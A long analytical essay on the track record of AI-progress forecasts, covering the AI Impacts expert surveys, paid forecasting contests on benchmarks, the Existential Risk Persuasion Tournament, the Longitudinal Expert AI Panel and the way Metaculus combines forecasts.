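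The press mostly reported the researchers' dates for HLMI, which nobody can score yet, but the researchers also forecast when AI could do 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to winning a university mathematics contest. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, should it choose to. Each task went to a random group of at least 24 respondents. Some gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, the shortest being ten years.

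Grace and colleagues were unsure how accurate their respondents' forecasts would be. Philip Tetlock had found that political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and AI progress seemed to depend on breakthroughs, which are even harder to predict. But long-run progress in many technologies has been very regular, and an average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

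### The score after six and a half years

Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the 32 tasks in February 2023. A task counted as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year, so he allowed an extra year for it to be done, comparing what the median respondent expected to be feasible after 5.5 years with what had publicly happened after 6.5. He judged that AI had met 10 of the milestones and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21.

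The survey gives only three points on each curve, so Levermore rounded down to the nearest one. For example, the median answers for transcribing speech as well as a person were a 10% chance at five years and 50% at ten, so he entered 10% for 5.5 years. He entered anything below 10% as 10%. His table gives these results:

| Chance at 5.5 years, after rounding | Tasks | Judged met |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% (scored as 10%) | 4 | 0 |
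| 10% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

Levermore thought the rounding penalised the researchers unfairly. It distorts calibration, because the 20 forecasts in the second row ranged from 10% to 49% before rounding, and six successes out of 20 is a reasonable result for that range. But it hardly affects the Brier score, which is 0.22 if we draw straight lines between the three points instead. The researchers' score improves on tasks that happened and worsens about as much on tasks that didn't, such as beating the best human players at Angry Birds, where their probability rises from 50% to 80%.

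A score of 0.21 is better than 0.25, the score for saying 50% every time. But someone who said 31% for every task, the share that Levermore judged met, would also have scored 0.21. That person would have needed to know the share in advance, whereas the researchers predicted it nearly correctly without hindsight. Their knowledge of which tasks would come first improved their score very little. Of the parts of the score described earlier, discrimination improved it by 0.021 and miscalibration worsened it by 0.018. Nearly three quarters of the discrimination came from one correct forecast, that AI would play well enough to win the World Series of Poker.

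Levermore tested the same thing by shuffling the forecasts among the tasks. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. But he shuffled only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, so his shuffle made the researchers look better than an average one would have.

He also tested whether they would have done better by expecting everything later or sooner. Multiplying every waiting time by 1.2 worsened the score to 0.25, while dividing by 1.2 gave 0.24 and dividing by 1.5 gave 0.29. For multiplying by 1.5, he reported 0.26 in his summary and 0.27 in his main text. The larger figure matches his table only if chances below 10% count as zero. Under his stated rule, which rounds those chances up to 10%, all four shifted versions score between 0.23 and 0.25. The original dates still do best, but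 by less than he reported.

Those gaps are about as large as the effect of reversing one disputed ruling. Levermore called his judgments somewhat subjective and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 milestones met. He ruled that AI could explain its moves in games, although the survey's wording covers "any computer game that can be played well by a machine". He also ruled, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Reversing only the ruling on explanations would improve the score to 0.19, and reversing only the one on essays would worsen it to 0.24.

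Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. Their even-odds forecast was ten years for writing simple Python programs and for answering open-ended factual questions, and he judged that AI had done both by 2023. The forecast was four years for Angry Birds, five for beating the best StarCraft players, and five and a half for folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee, and he judged that AI had done none of these.

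Part of that pattern may arise because researchers forecast when milestones would be "feasible", while Levermore could count only what someone had done and disclosed. If no well-funded laboratory cared about Angry Birds, the missing result is only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. Laboratories did put great effort into language and code, so there is stronger evidence that researchers expected those too late than that they expected games too early. Laundry is a better test than games because a robot that could fold it would have obvious buyers.

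### The forecasts that fell due in 2026

For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of success within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The table shows eight of these tasks and the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest. The third column comes from the 2017 paper, which combined the answers to both forms of the question.

| Task | Years to 10%, 50% and 90% | Even-odds date, both forms combined (years) | Levermore's ruling, February 2023 |
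|---|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 3, 10, 20 | 8.2 | Met |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 5, 10, 20 | 7.8 | Met |
| Make video of a scene from a new angle | 5, 10, 20 | 11.6 | Met |
| Explain its own play in any game | 5, 10, 15 | 10.2 | Met |
| Compose a song good enough for the US top 40 | 5, 10, 20 | 11.4 | Not met |
| Imitate a particular artist's new song | 5, 10, 20 | 10.8 | Not met |
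| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 5, 10, 20 | 11.8 | Not met |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5, 10, 15 | 8.4 | Not met |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 15, 35, 55 | 33.8 | Not met |

Neither Levermore nor the survey's organisers made the informal judgments in this paragraph. The clearest case is the 2016 Python task, which was to write a sorting program from a specification and a few examples. By 2026 some staff at leading AI companies were delegating all of their coding to AI, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Transcription, video and game explanations count as met if we accept Levermore's rulings, and so do two of the other seven ten-year tasks, answering open-ended questions and answering questions with no definite answer. On this reading, six of the fifteen tasks were met, all at least three years before the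 even-odds date.

The songs are harder to judge, because a song can be good enough for the charts and still not reach them if it lacks promotion or a well-known singer. The race and the LEGO task have strict conditions. The robot must beat the fastest human runners through city streets, and the LEGO builder must assemble any set with hardware not designed for the purpose.

If none of the nine outstanding tasks became feasible by mid-2026, the least favourable case for AI, the total would be six, whereas forecasts of 50% imply seven or eight. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, six or fewer of the fifteen tasks would become feasible about 30% of the time, so even this case wouldn't show that researchers had expected AI progress too soon. Twelve or more would become feasible only about 2% of the time, so that total would be good evidence that they had expected it too late. These percentages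 treat the tasks as independent, which they aren't, so chance could produce either result more often.

The near-certain forecasts are a better test of overconfidence. The median respondent gave nine tasks at least a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years. Levermore had judged four of these met by 2023. The other five were phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry, and learning half of the Atari games in 20 minutes of play. A calibrated group should be wrong about roughly one of the nine tasks, and would be wrong about three or more only about 5% of the time. The researchers were therefore probably overconfident about games and robots unless at least three of the remaining five tasks were feasible by the middle of 2026.

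In mathematics, by contrast, the forecasts seem to have been too late. The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. AI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad doesn't resolve that forecast, because the Olympiad is for school pupils. But both contests require proofs for hard problems with known solutions, and it would now be surprising if AI took another 25 years to match the best Putnam entrants.

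### Asking for a year or for a probability

Whether a 2016 forecast has come due depends on the wording of the question. Respondents asked when AI would produce a top-forty song gave a median of ten years. Those asked for the chance of this happening within ten years gave a median of 27.5%, whereas a figure consistent with the first group's answer would be 50%.

Respondents also gave later forecasts for HLMI when asked for a probability instead of a date. The median date for a 50% chance was 40 years away, but the median chance within 40 years was 30%. After controlling for region, seniority, citations and gender, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who gave dates expected HLMI in about 29% fewer years than those who gave probabilities, though the effect was only just statistically significant. Across ten of the narrow tasks, Levermore found that asking for a probability produced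 later forecasts for five, the same forecast for three and earlier ones for two.

Nobody knows which form gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and read off the year at which the average reached 50%. By this method, 20 of the 32 tasks were expected to become feasible within ten years, compared with 28 by the medians that Levermore used from the same survey. If 22 tasks had become feasible by mid-2026, AI could appear to be ahead of the forecasts by the first count and behind them by the second. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging the curves both require judgment.

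The wording of the event can affect forecasts far more than the form of the answer. In 2016 the average forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years and of "full automation of labor" within 122 years. Full automation meant that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. HLMI meant that machines could do every task better and more cheaply, including the tasks in every occupation, so full automation can't come after HLMI. Yet the researchers surveyed put it 77 years later. Sarma and colleagues discuss a similar gap in the 2023 survey, but they use an older, looser definition of HLMI, which makes the inconsistency look milder than it was.

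A forecaster whose own answers about the distant future are 77 years apart may still be good at predicting next year's benchmark scores. But the inconsistency shows that many respondents didn't have a settled view of when machines would gain particular abilities.

### Repeating the survey

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019. Its results are hard to compare with those of the other surveys because Zhang's team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* kept almost all of the 2016 wording and again surveyed authors from the same two conferences, with 738 respondents.

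Keeping the wording makes the surveys comparable, but later respondents may be predicting dates for tasks AI can already do. Levermore ruled in February 2023 that AI could make video of a scene from a new angle. TIME reported that the organisers put the task to researchers again that October. If he was right, anyone who gave a future date was wrong about what AI could already do, which is a reason to doubt their forecasts. This criticism applies most to the 2022 respondents, who answered between June and August, months before Levermore made his ten positive rulings in February 2023. If his rulings hold, any of them who placed one of those ten tasks several years away was wrong within months.

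These respondents' apparent failure to notice progress may partly be a disagreement about the standard for success. The survey describes the video task as making a realistic film of a walk through a house from footage that took a very different path, and a careful person could have doubted in 2023 that any system did this reliably. Asking how many years remain also encourages answers above zero.

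In the October 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals considered 39 tasks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that the combined forecasts gave at least even odds by 2028 to three new or revised milestones: building a payment-processing website from scratch, making a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one, and downloading and fine-tuning a large language model without help. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose.)

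Evidence from 2026 suggests that the two software milestones have arrived early or are close to doing so. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. One automated system took a project from the first idea through the experiments to a finished paper, which got through a workshop's peer review. Anthropic says that AI wrote more than 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. A system that can run experiments on models for days can very probably fine-tune a model.

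None of this formally resolves the forecasts. The code figure describes a company's use of its own product, and code that engineers approve piece by piece is different from a whole payment site that a system builds alone. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve. An event that arrives two years before its even-odds date also doesn't make the forecast wrong, because the forecaster gave a substantial chance to its arriving that early. We could conclude that the 2023 respondents expected progress too late only if most of the 39 tasks, including the physical ones, were achieved early.

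Even so, the 2023 respondents gave much earlier dates than those surveyed in 2016. In that first survey, the median respondent expected AI to be able to write a *New York Times* bestseller in 30 years, around 2046. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, the 2023 respondents expected it before 2030.

### Who answers

Most researchers invited to these surveys don't reply, and those who do may think differently about AI. To limit self-selection by people with strong views, Grace and colleagues kept their 2016 survey to 12 minutes and left its subject out of the invitation. They then compared respondents with a random sample of researchers who hadn't answered. Respondents had spent less time in the field on average (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,700 against 4,500), and a smaller share were women (5% against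 10%). Grace and colleagues call these differences small. More reassuringly, they found that neither seniority nor citations predicted when a person expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Where respondents had studied mattered much more. Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. A different mix of the two groups would therefore change the survey's overall date, even if no individual changed their forecast.

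The response rate fell to 15% in 2023. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. The organisers had found that most of the groups they could identify responded at similar rates, which answers part of the objection, but they couldn't compare the opinions of people who didn't respond. The objection is also stronger for questions about AI's dangers than for questions about milestones such as assembling LEGO. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that people underrate the survey's methods, perhaps because the organisers described them too briefly.

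The latest survey has the lowest response rate so far. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations, got 2,052 replies (about 10%), and kept 1,580 of them after removing people they had invited by mistake. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to choose whom to invite. These researchers also see new systems first, so having too few of them could make the forecasts of near-term milestones too late.

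### How the HLMI date has moved

Portfolio gives the year by which respondents to each survey thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. (Sarma and colleagues give 2060 for the 2022 survey.) Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. If the forecast had stayed at 2061, the wait would have fallen only to about 37 years.

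The revised answer of 2042 could turn out to be further from the truth than 2061 was, so these revisions don't show whether the forecasts became more accurate. If forecasters use evidence well, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise next, so a long run of changes in one direction would suggest that they keep reacting too little to progress. The changes here are only a weak clue to this, because there are just three of them and a different set of people answered each time, from two conferences at first and six venues later.

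The dates for full automation have been less steady. The forecast in the first survey, in 2016, was 122 years, or 2138. In the 2022 survey the date moved 26 years later, to 2164, even though the date for HLMI moved slightly earlier and HLMI would bring about full automation. The full automation date then came forward to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the latest survey. It is now 56 years after the HLMI date, and Portfolio reports that the organisers still don't know why the gap is so large.

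## Tournaments and panels that paid or recruited forecasters

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, launched a forecasting contest that paid for accuracy, which the AI Impacts surveys did not do. It ran on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters typically earn money under a proper scoring rule. Entrants predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark question had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years.

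### Four benchmarks on Hypermind

Two of the benchmarks, MATH (problems from mathematics competitions) and MMLU, tested language and reasoning. Something Something v2 tested whether a system could recognise what was happening in a short video. The fourth used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, to test adversarial robustness, the ability to classify images correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly to fool the system. The table gives the forecasters' point estimates for June 2022 and the results.

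| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 (adversarial robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many of the forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The MATH and MMLU results fell in the far upper tails of the forecasts. The video and robustness results were some way from the centre of the forecasts, but at values the forecasters had considered possible. A calibrated group would have two or more of four results fall outside its 90% ranges about 5% of the time if the questions were independent, and probably more often if they were correlated.

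Steinhardt concluded that AI capabilities were advancing faster than forecasters expected and safety properties more slowly, which worried him. The evidence is much stronger for capabilities. Robustness was less than four points below the forecast, on a single benchmark, and within the forecasters' range.

The size of the MATH error also depended on timing. Google published its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The best previous score was about 7%, so if Google had waited until July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high. The forecasts for later years would still have been too low. The forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, but the best score had already reached 69.6% by June 2023.

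Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average payout was only about $80 per benchmark for four years of forecasts. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had published his entries, later estimated a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

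Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, using software that didn't limit the range of its forecast. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Low pay and software limits therefore can't fully explain the error on MATH, although they might explain much of the error on MMLU.

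### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score by then was the 69.6% mentioned above, from a version of GPT-4 that its developers had trained further to write solutions step by step. GPT-4 also had the best MMLU score, 86.4%. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast.

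Hypermind's forecasters gave a narrower range for MATH than Steinhardt did, and the result fell within it. They missed badly again on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, which Steinhardt publicly said looked too low. He calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would produce a score of about 74.2% without any new ideas. Forecasts stayed open for another four weeks, but the final range was still far below the actual score of 86.4%.

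Steinhardt had published his reasoning as well as his numbers, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. For MATH he had listed several possible improvements, including more mathematical training data and better prompting, and found a gain of 14 points easy to imagine. The actual gain was about 19 points. He judged that most of it came from sources he had listed. However, he had overlooked that newer models would train on more data in general, and that a new model could be worse than an old one in some respects. (The winning model had less additional training on mathematics than Minerva.)

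Steinhardt made no gross error, since both results fell near the middle of his ranges, but two results can't establish much skill. Sarma and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence that researchers improved is thin, because nobody had collected their forecasts systematically in 2021. Steinhardt was surprised by the Hypermind forecasts, and he inferred from this and from informal conversations that most researchers would have done worse than Hypermind's forecasters. In one conversation, someone called the MATH dataset pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI could do. A year later, the evidence on researchers consisted of Steinhardt's own two forecasts and some expert forecasts for 2024 that hadn't yet come due.

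Contests like this can also lose the people who know most. One participant in the Hypermind contest said they declined to forecast MMLU in the 2022 tournament because they had known GPT-4's score months before it was public. Others thought such a person should forecast anyway, since the aim is accuracy. But employees and early testers have usually promised to keep such information secret, so a public contest may measure what well-informed outsiders believe.

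### Experts and superforecasters in the same tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) offers a fairer comparison of experts with superforecasters because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half from each group. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for more debate, and everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

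*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Minerva's MATH result came out during the tournament. In the first stage, superforecasters had put the 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 at 55%, and Minerva nearly reached that score two years early. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, possibly because they had heard about Minerva before they submitted. Superforecasters raised their forecasts by the final stage. One participant cited the Hypermind contest's failed MATH forecasts as a warning not to underestimate progress.

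Even after this correction, both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
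| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad row is the easiest to interpret. It gives the height of the forecasters' curve at the date when the event happened.

The institute's summary refers to the probability of "the achieved outcomes" but doesn't define the phrase. For a benchmark score, the most natural reading is the chance of a score at least as high as the one an AI system reached, because a forecaster who spreads probability over a continuous range gives almost none to any exact value. On MATH, for example, the experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. On this reading, a score they gave a 21.4% chance would lie between those two figures, probably in the high 80s.

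The institute might instead have divided the scale into bands and reported the probability of the band containing the result. The percentages would then depend on how wide the bands were, and 43.5% on QuALITY could be an excellent forecast. The comparison between the groups would still hold, since experts assigned higher probabilities to all four outcomes. The calculations below assume the first reading.

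If forecasters are calibrated, each result is equally likely to fall at any percentile of their forecast distribution, so the percentages in each column should average about 50% over many questions. With four independent questions, an average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% would occur about once in a thousand times, and one as low as the experts' 24.6% about 4% of the time. If the pace of AI progress linked the results so closely that they were effectively one question, those chances would be about 10% and 25%. The superforecasters were therefore probably biased towards slow progress, while bad luck is a more plausible explanation for the experts' results. The institute also chose to highlight these four AI results, and the resolved questions included other indicators of AI progress.

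Only the Olympiad result fell outside the superforecasters' central 90% ranges, which run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and no result fell outside the experts'. Both groups had allowed for fast progress on the benchmarks but centred their forecasts too low. Their errors suggest a directional bias, with less sign of overconfidence than on Hypermind. In August 2023, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would, but neither did.

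### Accuracy beyond AI

The experts' advantage on AI did not make them more accurate overall. Across all 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Forecasts about climate technology help explain how the two groups could be equally accurate overall. Both overestimated progress, the experts more than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast for the cost of renewable hydrogen was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For the carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air in 2024, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

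In both fields the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts look better on AI, which progressed quickly, and worse on climate technology, which progressed slowly. Their knowledge of AI may still have helped, as the Minerva episode suggests. But experts may also tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would produce good AI forecasts during a boom without special foresight. Results from two fields aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

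Both groups of participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. But individual participants did not beat the two simplest baselines, assuming no change and continuing the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On a question about a rare disaster within two years, always predicting "no change" is nearly unbeatable, and a thoughtful person who gives the disaster a 3% chance will usually score slightly worse. For direct air capture, assuming no change would also have avoided most of the participants' error.

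The result is less informative about forecasts of AI benchmarks, where scores were rising quickly. A forecast of no change on MATH after Minerva would have been 50.3% for 2024, far below both the experts' median forecast and the actual score. The "no change" rule's good average came from other subjects. Continuing the trend is a stronger baseline for AI, but it isn't always obvious which trend to continue. Before Minerva, for instance, the published MATH scores gave little indication of a jump of more than 40 points.

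The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it also beat the "no change" rule, though not trend extrapolation. Taking the median cancels errors in opposite directions, but it can't remove an error that most forecasters share, such as expecting AI to improve too slowly.

The organisers had also hoped that short-range accuracy would indicate whose views on long-term dangers deserve more trust. They divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't show that people alarmed about AI forecast better than sceptics, or the reverse. The accuracy scores combined questions about AI, nuclear weapons, energy and disease,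 so they might hide a relationship specific to AI. But so few AI questions had resolved that a separate AI score would depend mainly on who had expected fast progress between 2022 and 2025.

### A virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked experts and superforecasters about biological risks from language models, in a study announced in July 2025 as *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*. One question was when a model would match virologists on a test of their specialist knowledge. Both groups expected this to take longer than it did.

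This error is in the same direction as those on MATH and MMLU, in a subject where the experts knew far more about the test's contents than about AI. But this is only one milestone, and matching virologists on a test doesn't show that a model can do their laboratory work. A forecaster could be wrong about when a model would match virologists on the test and still be right about how much it would help someone in practice.

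### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most participants in the 2022 tournament forecast AI only once or twice, so their results can't show whether they learned from their errors. The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys people every month. The surveys began in June 2025 and will continue until 2028. The project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people working in the AI industry.

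Few of LEAP's questions have resolved, but results have already exceeded some of the forecasts. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best model solved none of these problems without external tools. The median LEAP expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute says the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher.

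The percentages are less informative than they look, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post, because the hard set had only 15 problems. On that set, 14% was about two problems and 33% was five. When the panel answered, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total.

Luck could also contribute. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. Because the question asks for the best score by any model over a year of attempts, a lucky result is especially likely to become the record, and forecasters should have allowed for this. They still missed under the terms of the question, but the miss is weaker evidence about how fast programming ability improved.

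A question from spring 2026 used a finer measure, the 80% time horizon, which is tracked by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public.

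On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the record was already close to the expert and superforecaster medians with more than seven months left. It had already passed the public median. The record can't fall unless METR revises its measurements, so the expert median will prove too low if METR tests a model by December with a horizon about 20 minutes longer.

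The forecast on this question doesn't yet count as a miss. A forecaster could expect the record to jump early in the year and then stay level, and the median doesn't show when the jump was expected. METR also publishes measurements irregularly, so the doubling within three weeks partly reflects when it added one model.

### When will AI match the forecasters?

LEAP also asked its panel when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, another of the institute's projects. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of forecasts superforecasters made in 2024. In the panel's fifth survey, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Superforecasters had usually expected slower progress than experts when the two groups disagreed, but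 here they gave the earliest date.

The superforecasters' early date didn't necessarily mean that they were impressed, judging by the reasons quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to large amounts of data helps an AI system. Developers can also enter several systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise these limits, but the institute's full report mentions similar ones.

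By July 2026 the milestone seemed much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. These questions often require judgement about unusual events. A few months earlier, Good Judgment had described superforecasters as almost 50% more accurate on these questions than the nearest AI system.

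This doesn't settle the panel's question, because matching the superforecasters isn't the same as beating them. The comparison also becomes less reliable over time, because the human forecasts date from 2024 and the AI systems now answer different questions. The institute estimates how the superforecasters would have done on the new questions, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

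Other comparisons from 2026 suggest that AI and top human forecasters are nearly tied. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claims that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on conventional questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus tournament that summer, but the difference was far too small to be statistically significant. If AI systems move clearly ahead before 2028, all three of LEAP's median dates will have been too late.

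### The disputed scenario question

One LEAP question caused a dispute about what the panel had forecast. The institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and completes years of research in days or weeks. The institute at first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

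The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. The blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and that many respondents had probably misread the long and complicated question.

Suppose one panelist is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another sees a 30% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone chooses it, and a 70% chance that nobody does. Both expect an average share of 30%, so both might enter the same number despite very different views about AI. The second panelist's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. It is 30% if the penalty is the square of the distance from the actual share, but 0%, the result he thinks more likely, if the penalty is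 the distance itself.

The institute asked about votes because no measurement will show which scenario best describes 2030. It planned to use the panel's later judgement as the outcome, which would let it reward accurate answers. After the criticism, it revised its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It maintained that the error didn't affect the report's main findings.

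Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and panelists had no option for less progress. One of the report's authors replied that panelists had only to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered weaker outcomes, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached it. The institute agreed to add the words "best matching" when presenting the results. Still, if panelists disagree this much about what AI can do now, their votes in 2030 may reflect how they read the scenarios as much as how accurate the forecasts were.

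Titotal's proposed replacement would ask directly for the probability of each level of progress and use separate questions for scoring. LEAP's later question about AGI still relies on the panel as judge, but it asks directly for the probability that more than half of panelists will agree that AGI exists before 2100, so a panelist's answer has only one meaning.

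## The record of prediction platforms on AI questions

Tournaments and panels choose their forecasters, but most prediction platforms let anyone answer. Three analyses from 2021 and 2023 scored the AI forecasts on Metaculus, with seemingly conflicting results. One found almost no overconfidence, another found that forecasters only narrowly beat chance, and Metaculus concluded that they beat it comfortably. The analysts used different questions, took the forecasts at different times and didn't all score the same kind of combined forecast.

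### How platforms combine forecasts

Metaculus's community prediction is the median of the probabilities its users give, with recent answers counting for more. If nine users say 10% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 10%, whether the tenth is misinformed or the only one who has read the relevant paper. A critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* objects that users can't stake more when they know more, so someone bluffing counts as much as an expert. But the median also keeps wild and joking answers from skewing the forecast.

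Metaculus developed a second combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction. It gives more weight to users with good track records and then "extremises" the result (pushes it further from 50%). The usual reason is that each user has only part of the evidence, so the group should be more confident than its typical member.

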